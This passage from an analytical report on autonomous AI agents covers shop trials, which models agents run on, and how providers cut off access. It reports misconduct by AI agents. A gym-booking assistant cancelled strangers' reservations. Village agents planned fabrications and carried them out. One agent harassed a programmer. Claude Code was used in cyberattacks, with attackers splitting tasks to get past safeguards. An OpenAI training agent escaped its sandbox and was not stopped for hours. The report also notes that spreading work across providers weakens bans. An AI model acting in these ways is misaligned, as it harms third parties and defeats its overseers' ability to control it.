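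So many things changed at once that nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the model. Anthropic gives much of the credit to the checking procedure. It is less impressed by Seymour Cash, an agent it added as chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic's staff, who were the customers, were also tiring of pressing for deals by then.

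The agent did worse with new customers when Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test both versions of the system in their newsroom. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the reporters persuaded the agent to give away its stock, including a PlayStation 5. The second phase is therefore good evidence that an agent with better tools can sell snacks to mostly friendly colleagues, but it does little to show that the agent could keep a shop solvent among strangers.

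### A shop and a café in 2026

Andon Labs next tested an agent with the general public. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store run by Luna, an agent based on Claude. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, which it predicted it would do in three months. The founders correctly thought this unlikely. By September $60,000 was left and revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At that rate the money would last another seven or eight months, perhaps longer if the early spending was mostly on opening the store.

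Accounts differ on who makes the decisions. The agent's replies in a Sherwood News interview described it as making all the strategic decisions, with help on "certain things" from advisers at Andon Labs. SFGate's reporter wrote that people have to approve any decision the agent makes. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he felt almost as if he ran the store himself while the AI kept a checklist. The clerk is the best source of the three on daily work in the shop, but not on what happens at Andon Labs.

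In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the agent had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and first needed a reminder. Whoever reminded it had a large part in the decision. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the store except marketing Andon Labs. The store certainly generates publicity, but a company interested only in looking good would be unlikely to display the store's sales on monitors in an empty shop.

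The most recent results come from a café in Stockholm, which Andon Labs opened in mid-April 2026 and which is run by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and advertised for staff. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said Mona made these mistakes because the model forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its limited context. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports sales of $5,700 in roughly the first month, with more than $16,000 of the $21,000 budget spent.

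Three days after Landymore's article, the trade publication PYMNTS ran a headline saying that business had "boomed". Curiosity probably accounted for much of the early trade. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the model cost at least as much as the café took in. That comparison leaves out rent, wages and ingredients. Like Automaton's developers, Andon Labs has yet to show an agent that covers its full costs.

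### Calendar time and unattended time

The Village has been going since April 2025, but its agents were switched off for most of that time. The running hours on AI Digest's timeline add up to 449 for the first 213 days, or about 9% of the time. The kindness goal lasted five days, during which the agents ran for 19 hours. MJ Rathbun ran for 59 hours without a break, about as long as the Village runs in three weeks at 20 hours a week.

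People also intervened during the runs, so running time overstates how long the agents worked unattended. When the Village ran for 20 hours a week, staff typically sent one message to start the goal and one to four more to steer it, an average of one message every four to ten running hours, not counting any email approvals. The shops needed people much more often because the models could not do physical work such as stocking shelves.

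| Trial | Physical work | Money | Corrections, approvals and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | Little, as most goals are online | Sage pays about $10,000 a month for computing | Steering messages, approval of outreach, pauses to fix faults |
| Project Vend, first phase | Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee | Bankruptcy below $0 | Staff challenged false claims and bad prices |
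| Project Vend, second phase | Staff delivered and stacked goods in three cities | A person checked each purchase | Staff stopped an illegal contract for onions and removed a colleague the agent had declared chief executive |
| Andon Market | Clerks, formally employed by Andon Labs | $100,000 to start | Approval of decisions, reminder of the attendance policy |
| Stockholm café | Baristas | $21,000 to start | No count published |

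None of the organisations has published a count of restarts. In the Village, new sessions start automatically, so a count would be a poor measure of human help unless it separated automatic starts from repairs by staff.

A more useful measure would be the longest period in which an agent kept acting without anyone correcting it, approving anything or repairing the software. In Project Vend, for example, staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Claudius and Seymour Cash had been exchanging messages all night. One exchange about "eternal transcendence" included a claimed duration of 12 hours and 47 minutes. Little came of it because the shop was closed to most customers at that hour, but the same lapse in an agent that could email strangers or move money might have been expensive.

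Organisers may be watching a run even when they go a long time without intervening. The Village's organisers could read every message during the kindness goal, and they let the emails continue for four days. They usually avoid intervening because they want to see what the agents do.

### Open records and well-meaning operators

Outsiders can check the organisers' claims against the Village's logs. Willison used them to reconstruct the email to Pike within a day, whereas nobody has been able to establish whether MJ Rathbun's operator ordered its attack. In November 2025 Tekofsky wrote that the organisers had not seen an agent state an intention to deceive and then act on it. They later corrected this after reviewing 109,000 summaries of the models' reasoning and finding 64 cases in which an agent planned to fabricate something, such as a web address, and then did. Sage has since opened more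 than a year of transcripts to researchers. Anthropic has published charts and chosen episodes from Project Vend, from which readers can learn about the project's failures but not how typical those failures were.

Having a named operator also made complaints effective. The email Pike received included the project's name and web address, and the rules changed the next day. By contrast, MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator left the agent running for almost a week after its attack.

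These trials provide little evidence about how agents would behave under an operator who means harm. Anthropic's staff and the Journal's reporters were often hostile customers, but the people in charge of Claudius wanted it to behave and stepped in when it did not. An operator who wanted to spam programmers would have had no reason to add an approval step. Close observation may also affect how the agents behave. Tekofsky notes that by late 2025 they more often assumed they were in a test, as when Gemini 3 Pro referred to the date "in this simulation". An agent that assumes it is in a test might be more careful than it would be elsewhere, or less careful because it does not expect anyone to be hurt.

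In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the system it uses to run its own businesses, so that other people could let agents run a company with access to email, telephones and bank accounts. Andon Labs hopes to learn from many more experiments than it could run itself. The new operators will have their own reasons for starting an agent, and some will watch it much less closely than a research company does.

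## Which models the agents ran on, and why

Claudius ran on Anthropic's Claude and Mona runs on Google's Gemini, so the company that made the model could have stopped either shopkeeping agent by refusing its requests to the model. Many people assume the same is true of nearly all autonomous agents, which would mean that a handful of companies could switch most of them off.

### The named agents

The table covers the best-known agents and one obscure one, an OpenClaw assistant that tried to get its user into a gym session in August 2026. Willison (2026) quotes the assistant's report that the booking website let anyone cancel other people's reservations. The assistant had tried this on the person at the top of the waiting list and reported that "it actually went through".

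| Agent | Model | Who served the model | Who held the accounts | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT | GPT-3.5 according to The Decoder, GPT-4 according to others | OpenAI | Anonymous operator | Good for the provider, disputed for the model |
| Truth Terminal | Fine-tuned Llama with 70 billion parameters | Unknown | Andy Ayrey | Good for the model, from Ayrey's interview with Agnew and other accounts |
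| Marc AIndreessen (ai16z) | Unknown | Unknown | Shaw Walters and his team | Poor: the framework's code is public, but not this agent's settings |
| tee_hee_he | Unknown | A host reached through OpenRouter | The sealed program for seven days, then its developers | Fair: the developers described the route but not the model |
| Spore.fun agents | Unknown | Unknown | Sealed programs, with a kill switch for the developers | Poor for the model, good for the hardware |
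| Lobstar Wilde | Unknown | An unnamed provider | Nik Pash | Poor: only a remark about the provider's limit on tool names |
| MJ Rathbun | Several, unnamed | Several companies | Anonymous operator | Poor: only the operator's statement |
| Gym-booking assistant | Claude Opus 4.6 | Presumably Anthropic | Its user | Fair: one published quotation |
| AI Village | Many, including GPT, Claude and Gemini models | Presumably their developers | Sage | Good: public logs |
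| Project Vend | Claude Sonnet 3.7, later 4 and 4.5 | Anthropic | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Good: Anthropic's own reports |
| Luna (Andon Market) | Claude | Presumably Anthropic | Andon Labs | Fair: press reports |
| Mona (Stockholm café) | Gemini | Presumably Google | Andon Labs | Fair: press reports |

Six of the twelve entries used closed models, one used an open model, and the other five are unknown. These counts only weakly support the usual assumption, because four of the six closed entries are trials by research organisations. Those organisations picked well-known models because they wanted to study them, and Anthropic used its own.

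Individuals or small teams started the other eight. Two of these used closed models, one used an open model, and all five agents whose models are unknown are in this group. The share using closed models could therefore be anywhere from a quarter to seven-eighths.

### What the frameworks chose by default

The settings in public agent software give a better idea of what ordinary users ran. In spring 2023, Auto-GPT's settings file had a field for an OpenAI key but none for an open model. According to the release notes for version 0.4.4, from that summer, GPT-4 was once again the default for "smart" work, such as selecting the agent's next command. By 2024, the documentation listed settings for models hosted by the company Groq and for a model running on the user's own computer, but the default for smart work was still a version of GPT-4.

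ElizaOS let users choose the model from the start, and Gao and colleagues claim that its design will let it support more model providers than any other framework. So we can infer almost nothing about an agent's model from the fact that it used ElizaOS.

OpenClaw is equally flexible. A Datawhale tutorial explains that it "has no AI brain of its own" and that one command switches it from a Claude model to a GPT model or to a Llama model running on the user's machine. But its developers clearly favoured Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time. When the project was still called Clawdbot, its docs said that "nothing comes close to Opus" for a personal assistant and suggested Anthropic's $200-a-month subscription. In early 2026, OpenClaw's README, the introductory page for the code, repeated the advice for Opus 4.6.

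By the autumn the advice no longer favoured one company. OpenClaw's *Models CLI*, the official guide to model settings, advises users to choose the strongest recent model available to them as their primary model, and to avoid older or weaker models for agents that use tools or read text from strangers. OpenClaw defaults to GPT-6 Astra for users who set it up with an OpenAI account and don't choose a model.

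Default settings show which model was easiest to use, but not which models people ended up using. They also don't show that one agent may use several models. The sample settings in OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent models* list Claude Opus 4.6 as the primary model and MiniMax M2.7 as the fallback, which OpenClaw tries if Claude fails. An agent set up this way runs on a closed model almost all the time, but Anthropic could not stop it just by cutting off its access to Claude.

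### What agents use on the model marketplaces

OpenRouter, the service tee_hee_he used, lets customers use models from dozens of developers through one account. Its usage figures cover far more agents than anyone could study individually. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens that passed through the service between December 2025 and November 2026.

The company sorts its customers' API keys (the credentials programs use to connect) by how they are used. It combines seven signals, including how often a key's requests involve tools and how quickly one request follows another, into a score from 0 to 1. Keys that score at least 0.5 count as agentic and those below 0.25 as human. A typical conversation in October had about 112 turns on an agentic key and 6 on a human one, and 80% of agentic requests involved tools, compared with 1% of human ones.

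Agentic keys sent 19% of all tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of tokens going to open-weight models rose from 31% to 78%. Much of both increases must have come from the same customers. In the week of 9 November, open-weight models processed 73% of tokens. Even if every token from non-agentic keys (21% of the total) went to open-weight models, agentic keys would still have sent them another 52% of the total. That is about two-thirds of everything the agentic keys sent, and the real share was probably higher.

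Customers spent nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models. Agentic keys accounted for 54% of all spending in November, so agents spent at least half of their money on closed models, even if all the spending on open models was theirs. Closed-model tokens cost roughly eight to ten times as much as open-model tokens on average, so customers seem to have used closed models sparingly, probably for work where quality mattered most.

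A similar change occurred on a second marketplace, Vercel's AI Gateway. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 56% of the gateway's tokens in August 2026, their first majority there.

Most of this open-weight traffic goes to cheap models rather than the best ones. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week ending 7 December lists one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first with 77.8 trillion tokens, more than the next nine models combined. Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth with 9.8 trillion. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, processed about 5 trillion.

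OpenClaw users run a wider range of models than the project's recommendations suggest. In spring 2026, OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* page showed that they had used 390 models through the service.

These numbers probably overstate how popular open models are with agents in general. People join a marketplace to compare prices or switch between models, while a satisfied Claude user can pay Anthropic directly and never appear in the data. Anyone who used OpenClaw through a flat-rate Claude subscription is missing for the same reason. The data also leaves out operators who run a model at home, which makes open models look less popular, but there are probably far fewer of these operators.

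Counting tokens also gives busy agents more weight. An agent that resends its whole history to the model every few seconds can use more tokens than thousands that wake twice a day, and low prices encourage that kind of use. Figures for particular programs are also incomplete, because OpenRouter ranks only the apps that opt in to tracking.

OpenRouter acknowledges that "agentic" is a broader label than "autonomous", since a person may be closely supervising an agentic key. Many of these keys must belong to coding assistants whose users are at their desks. Agents deliberately released in public are a tiny part of this traffic, and nobody has measured them separately.

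Still, these biases can't explain so large a change, because most of them applied equally in December 2025, when open models had less than a third of the tokens. Around then, nearly all of the 30 large commercial agents in the AI Agent Index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Most agents probably used closed models until early 2026. By that autumn, closed models no longer accounted for most of the text agents processed on these two marketplaces, but it was unclear whether most agents overall still used them.

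### Why operators chose closed models

When ChaosGPT ran in April 2023, people building agents had hardly any choice of model. A timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists only one notable open-weight model before then, Meta's first LLaMA, from that February. SemiAnalysis calls Llama 2 70B, released that July, the first open model to approach the best closed ones.

Later operators did have a choice, and the main argument for closed models was that they were better at long tasks, where small differences in reliability compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. In practice agents can correct some of their errors, but a model that is slightly worse in a chat may still be much worse at running a project for a day. OpenRouter writes that in January and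 February 2026 only a few developers had models that performed well at this kind of work.

Closed models were also thought to be safer. OpenClaw's README recommended Opus for its better resistance to prompt injection and its strength on long inputs. The attack tests on cryptocurrency agents partly support this, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted nearly all prompt injection but not false memories.

Hardware was another obstacle. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* describes how one of the research firm's analysts looked for a way to run an OpenClaw assistant at home in April 2026. The analyst's gaming PC had a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Apple's desktop computers with 256 gigabytes were back-ordered by about five months, and Apple had stopped selling the 512-gigabyte version.

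Even that version would have been too small for the largest open models. Amazon Ergo, released in December 2026, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 550 gigabytes, more than 20 such graphics cards can hold. A 35-billion-parameter model compressed the same way needs about 17.5 gigabytes and fits on one card, but it is much weaker.

For a while, flat-rate subscriptions made closed models cheap as well as convenient. When Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw under its subscriptions, the Forrester analyst's assistant started costing $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 a month. The most expensive subscription OpenClaw's developers recommended was $200 a month, so heavy users had been getting at least 73% off the metered price. Whether Anthropic lost money on them depends on its computing costs, which can't be worked out from the list price.

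The analyst then used OpenRouter to send the assistant's requests to Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the cost fell by a factor of about 20. The analyst found that everyday assistance did not need Opus or even the smaller Sonnet, but that Claude was still worth the money for serious coding.

### The cost of running all day

An operator who wants to use an open model can pay per token or rent a whole machine by the hour. OpenRouter's figures are enough to calculate the hourly price below which renting costs less.

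In October 2026 the average agentic request carried 86,200 tokens, nearly all of it earlier text that the program was resending to the model. An agent that makes one such request every minute uses about 124 million tokens a day. In the week of 9 November, the average price on agentic keys was 12 cents per million tokens, so this agent would cost about $14.90 a day, or 62 cents an hour. A rented machine would save money only if it cost less than that, including the hours when the agent was waiting.

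Renting becomes more attractive as an agent gets busier. The median gap between agentic requests was 8.5 seconds. At that pace, an agent running around the clock would send about 10,200 requests and 876 million tokens a day, which would cost $105, or $4.38 an hour.

The operator could instead run Amazon Ergo on rented chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Seven would barely hold the compressed model, so the operator would rent eight to leave some working space. At an assumed rent of $1 per chip per hour, the server would cost $192 a day, almost twice the price of tokens for even an agent working nonstop. The server would break even with two agents working nonstop or 13 making one request a minute, if it could keep up with them. Hosting companies can charge less because they share each machine among many customers.

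The comparison is rough, because 12 cents is an average over many models, most of them probably cheaper to run than Ergo. The average also depends on caching, in which the host stores text it has already processed for reuse. Uncached input costs nearly eight times as much as cached input, and output costs 28 times as much. Still, it is fairly safe to say that, for a single agent, paying by the token is normally cheaper than renting a machine large enough for a leading model.

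If the operator already owns the machine, the only extra expense is electricity. A gaming PC that draws 400 watts all day uses 9.6 kilowatt-hours, which comes to $1.44 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is still within the $1.25 to $2.50 a day that the Forrester analyst's figures imply for Kimi, a far more capable model than the PC could run. People who run models at home therefore need a reason other than saving money, such as privacy or not wanting to depend on a company.

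The prices customers pay have also fallen quickly, partly because they have moved to cheaper models. In early January, they paid $1.00 per million tokens on agentic keys, so the one-request-a-minute agent would have cost $124 a day.

### How far behind open models were in December 2026

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the gap between open and closed models in days. He takes an open model's score on the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time, and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high.

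On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind. A model's lag grows by a day each day after its release, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

The gap between open models and the leaders has not narrowed steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. But open models have become more capable. In 2024, even the leaders were poor at running an agent for a day, so a model two or three months behind them was poor at it too.

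Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model is adequate for jobs of less than eight hours, and that closed models have the advantage on jobs of eight to twelve hours.

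These lags may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis posted on LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests whose questions are public but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that some developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. Agents in the outside world face problems nobody has published in advance, so the lag on private tests may be more relevant to them.

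Even a lag of ten months would matter little for most of the agents in the table. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro matches the best public model of 1 September 2026, which is much newer than anything MJ Rathbun or Lobstar Wilde could have used in February. An operator could now use downloaded weights to repeat nearly everything those agents did. Closed models are still better at the longest and hardest tasks, and perhaps at resisting manipulation.

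### Three arrangements

Operators who pay a host to run an open-weight model can switch hosts and keep the same model, which they can't do with a closed API because only one company has the weights. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), a guide for people who had lost access to Claude, recommends a hosted open model as the quickest way to get an agent working again.

Changing hosts has become easier still. OpenRouter distributes requests among more than 80 hosting companies, according to *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026). Since 16 November, Hugging Face has sent its customers' language-model requests through OpenRouter, so two services that an operator might have treated as alternatives now depend on the same router. A ban by OpenRouter could therefore affect an operator on both, although many of the hosts presumably sell access directly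 too.

No outside party can withdraw an open-weight model that runs on the operator's own machine. Truth Terminal used an open-weight model, but we don't know whether Ayrey ran it on his own machine or on a rented server.

This last arrangement gives an operator the most independence and, for most people, the weakest model. The three-month lag applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro, not to a model small enough for a gaming PC. Running a leading open model without a hosting company takes hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory, which few people running agents as a joke or a hobby will buy.

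## What happened when access was withdrawn

There is no public evidence that a model provider has stopped one of the best-known unleashed agents. But providers have cut off other users because of costs, harmful conduct and, in one case, a government order. Social networks and other platforms have also closed agents' accounts. These cases are the closest thing to experiments on whether an agent can keep operating after losing something it depends on.

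### The OpenClaw subscription cut-off

Late on Friday 3 April 2026, Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, announced that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover outside agent frameworks, starting with OpenClaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 4 April. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) gives the date as 5 April.

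Some users already knew that access would be withdrawn. On 27 March, Hugging Face had published its guide to moving OpenClaw agents to open models. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, said that he and the investor Dave Morin had tried to talk Anthropic out of the change but only delayed it by a week, so Anthropic may have first planned to act around the time the guide came out.

Cherny said that Anthropic had limited computing capacity and that its subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". According to The Next Web, an OpenClaw agent running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of computing at API prices, while the most expensive subscription cost $200 a month. Those must have been extreme cases, because at the $3 per million input tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4.6, $1,000 would buy 333 million tokens, nearly three times what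 an agent making one average-sized request a minute uses in a day. The Forrester analyst's assistant, at $25 to $50 a day, is probably a better guide to ordinary use, but a month at that rate would still cost several times the price of a subscription.

OpenClaw was also inefficient because it made poor use of caching. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) explains that Anthropic built its own tools to reuse stored text as often as possible, while outside tools often did not reuse it. OpenClaw's guide to using Claude, *Anthropic*, lists prices for a later model, Opus 5.5. At those prices, sending the same 100,000-token history 100 times costs $40 without reuse and about $2.50 with it.

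Anthropic continued to let OpenClaw use Claude. Subscribers could buy extra usage or connect through the API and pay per token. Anthropic gave them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, discounts of up to 30% on extra usage, and a refund if they asked for one. Some still reported that their costs rose 10 to 50 times.

Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features into its own product and then locking out open source. Cherny's explanation is more convincing, though the timing looks suspicious. The policy was meant to cover every outside framework, and Cherny himself contributed changes to OpenClaw that reduced its costs. A week later, Anthropic temporarily blocked Steinberger from Claude. He said he was using it only to check that OpenClaw updates would not break for Claude users (Reece, 2026, *Peter Steinberger temporarily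 blocked from Claude*).

In May Anthropic announced that from 15 June subscribers would get a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 for agents, charged at API prices. At the Forrester analyst's rate of spending, the $200 credit would have lasted four to eight days. Anthropic put the plan on hold on 15 June. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) says that, contrary to the April policy, use through third-party apps "still draw[s] from your subscription limits".

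Anthropic did not treat every tool the same way. In July, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) quoted a warning in another framework, Pi, that Anthropic would bill use of Pi per token and not count it towards the subscription. This is probably because OpenClaw can now send its requests through the Claude Code program on the user's computer, whereas Pi seems to have connected to the subscription directly. OpenClaw's guide warns users that Anthropic can change the billing again at any time.

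The best-known withdrawal of access for agents was a price rise that Anthropic partly reversed within three months. It shows that a provider can change the terms for a great many agents in a day, but it doesn't show what would happen if the provider refused to serve them at any price.

### How many users moved

Nobody has published a count of the users who left Claude. The Next Web cites an estimate of 135,000 OpenClaw agents running at the time, but doesn't say how many of them used Claude subscriptions. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports only that users "scrambled" over the weekend and that some were looking into models they could run themselves.

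Switching was easy. Travis Media's *How to Switch OpenClaw from Claude to ChatGPT (And Why Everyone Is)* says it takes about five minutes and leaves the agent's memory, schedule and chat channels unchanged. The guide is undated, but it mentions waiting for Anthropic to clarify its rules as an option, so it probably came out before April, and some users had probably already left by then. OpenAI let people run OpenClaw on a $20 ChatGPT subscription, so for many users the cheapest replacement for Claude was another closed model. The Next Web expected the offer to steer most users towards OpenAI's models.

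OpenRouter's usage figures are suggestive but lack a proper baseline. In early December 2026, no Claude model was among the ten that OpenClaw users ran most through OpenRouter. Eight of the ten came from Chinese developers, and the leader, StepFun's Step 5 Preview, processed 3.03 trillion tokens in a month, compared with 125 billion for the tenth. But Claude was not dominant on OpenRouter before the cut-off either. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* for 3 April had Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro first and Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 sixth and seventh. Eleven days later, CodeSOTA's *Which models do AI agents actually use?* also ranked MiMo first among the models that agents used, with Sonnet sixth.

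OpenRouter also has no record of what people used before they joined. Over eight months, users could have switched from Claude to cheaper and better models even without a cut-off.

Market share can fall sharply without customers leaving. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models processed about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025. By July 2026 the four leading American labs' closed models had only 23%, but their total use was still rising, so much of the change must have come from new work going to open models.

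### A model withdrawn by government order

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and forced the company to disable both models for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check its customers' nationality. The order cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said that, in the cases it had seen, the method had found only minor weaknesses that were already known.

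Fable 5 came back around the start of July. A week later, Anthropic removed it from ordinary subscriptions and made it pay-per-use (Mehta, 2026, *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*).

This was much more severe than the OpenClaw cut-off, because for almost three weeks no customer could buy access to Fable 5 at any price. Anthropic's other models kept working, so an agent with one of them as its fallback could have kept running. An agent without a fallback would have stopped until somebody changed its settings. There are no figures for how many agents were in either group.

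With an open-weight model, the most the government could have done at such speed was to order American hosting companies to stop serving it.

### Retired models

Model providers also withdraw models because they are old. In January 2026, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus, the model behind Andy Ayrey's Infinite Backrooms, from its standard API about 22 months after releasing it. The following month it retired Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had run the first Project Vend shop, after a year. Anthropic gave developers months of notice, but that doesn't help an agent if its operator no longer looks after it.

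What happens to such an agent depends on how its operator specified the model. In OpenClaw's settings, the short name "fable" now selects Fable 5.1, while the full name of Fable 5 still selects Fable 5. An agent set to the short name therefore switched models without any action by its operator. An agent tied to an exact version keeps that version until the provider retires it, when its requests fail and it stops unless the operator has set up a fallback.

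An agent can lose some of its recent reasoning when it moves to a new model. Stored reasoning from newer Claude models is tied to the model that produced it, so OpenClaw leaves it out after a switch, and switching back does not always restore it. The agent keeps its files and accounts, so it would still have a record of what it had been doing but might approach the work differently.

Model retirement may be the most reliable way abandoned agents stop, although nobody designed it for that purpose. It doesn't stop agents that use an open model on the operator's own machine, because such a model has no retirement date.

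### Bans for conduct

An early ban involved a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. The start-up Delphi built it on ChatGPT for a political group that supported Phillips. The Washington Post reported in January 2024 that OpenAI had suspended Delphi's account days before the New Hampshire primary for breaking rules against political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent. The group had asked Delphi to replace ChatGPT with open-source software, and the bot stayed online without ChatGPT for about a day before Delphi took it down.

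The bot only answered visitors, so it was not an autonomous agent in this report's sense. But its developers found a substitute almost immediately, even though open models were much weaker in early 2024, and the bot disappeared because the people running it gave up.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. It believed the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at a handful of decision points. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them. It is not known whether the group carried on with another model.

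The ban came after some of the damage was done, partly because the attackers had divided the work into small tasks that each looked innocent and had told the model it was doing legitimate security testing. The case is better evidence that a provider can detect a large criminal operation than that it can stop one early.

X's ban of ElizaOS was different because X did not supply the model. In June 2025 it suspended the accounts of the ElizaOS project and its founder, Shaw Walters. Eliza Labs sued two months later, alleging that X had demanded high licence fees and had obtained technical information from the company before launching similar products.

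The suspensions could not stop ElizaOS agents from running, because the code was public, each developer held their own keys, and agents could still work on services such as Discord. But the project lost the site where it found most of its audience, which was a serious loss because it had a token to promote.

Such bans have been more disruptive for smaller agents, such as samiopenlife's blogger and the Wikipedia editor Tom. Both programs remained intact but could no longer do much of what their operators had started them to do.

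### Why providers seldom act

A model provider can judge more of an agent's conduct than people often claim, because an agent normally resends its history with each request, and a request late in a long run may contain hours of earlier work. The provider still may not learn what happened after the program carried out a tool call, or how the people on the receiving end reacted. For example, a request to write a friendly thank-you note to a programmer would not have revealed that the recipient, Rob Pike, would be furious.

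A provider also cannot see what the agent sends to other providers, which is why MJ Rathbun's use of several mattered. Suppose an agent divides its work among three companies, and each has an even chance of detecting and banning it within a week. If they act independently, the chance that all three ban it within that week is only one in eight.

Most developers do not protect themselves against losing access by using more than one model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8% of the applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in April 2026. A ban by one provider would probably have interrupted most of these applications, but only until the developer chose another model, which OpenRouter makes unusually easy.

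The terms of use are another reason, since they mostly concern harm and payment. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page for Claude Code says that the advertised usage limits "assume ordinary, individual usage". It also forbids developers to route their users' requests through subscription accounts, and Anthropic reserves the right to enforce such restrictions "without prior notice". A separate usage policy prohibits harms such as fraud, harassment and cyberattacks. Neither prohibits leaving an agent running unsupervised, and such a ban would be strange because Anthropic sells tools for building agents.

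MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh may well have broken an existing rule against harassment, but someone would have had to connect an anonymous blog with a paying account before a provider could act. Expensive agents are much easier to spot because every request goes on a bill. This helps explain why Anthropic acted against thousands of them at once, while no provider is on record as acting against MJ Rathbun.

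Competition probably also discourages broad restrictions. When Anthropic raised the price of running OpenClaw, OpenAI offered a cheaper way to run it. A company that refused to serve unsupervised agents would lose customers and might not reduce the number of such agents.

### OpenAI's two and a half hours

A company that runs its own agent controls the program, the model and the machine, and can monitor all three. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached the public internet from an environment that was supposed to prevent this. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got online, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

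An agent making one request every 8.5 seconds, the median pace of agentic requests on OpenRouter, would make more than 1,000 requests in that time. OpenAI had the alert, the authority and the means to stop the run within 15 minutes. Most of the delay came after it acknowledged the problem and before it acted. Stan does not say what the staff did in between.

OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models and said it would not resume training that model. This was its second such pause. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that improvements made after the July attack on Hugging Face had not been enough.

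The episode bears on several proposals for compulsory off switches. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. A rival Senate bill would leave that decision to the companies. California's governor has told state officials to work towards a switch for leading models, with regular checks that it works. Those checks may be the most useful part, since OpenAI had a stop mechanism that failed when it was needed. None of these measures would do much about a small agent running on downloaded weights.

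### Cutting the power

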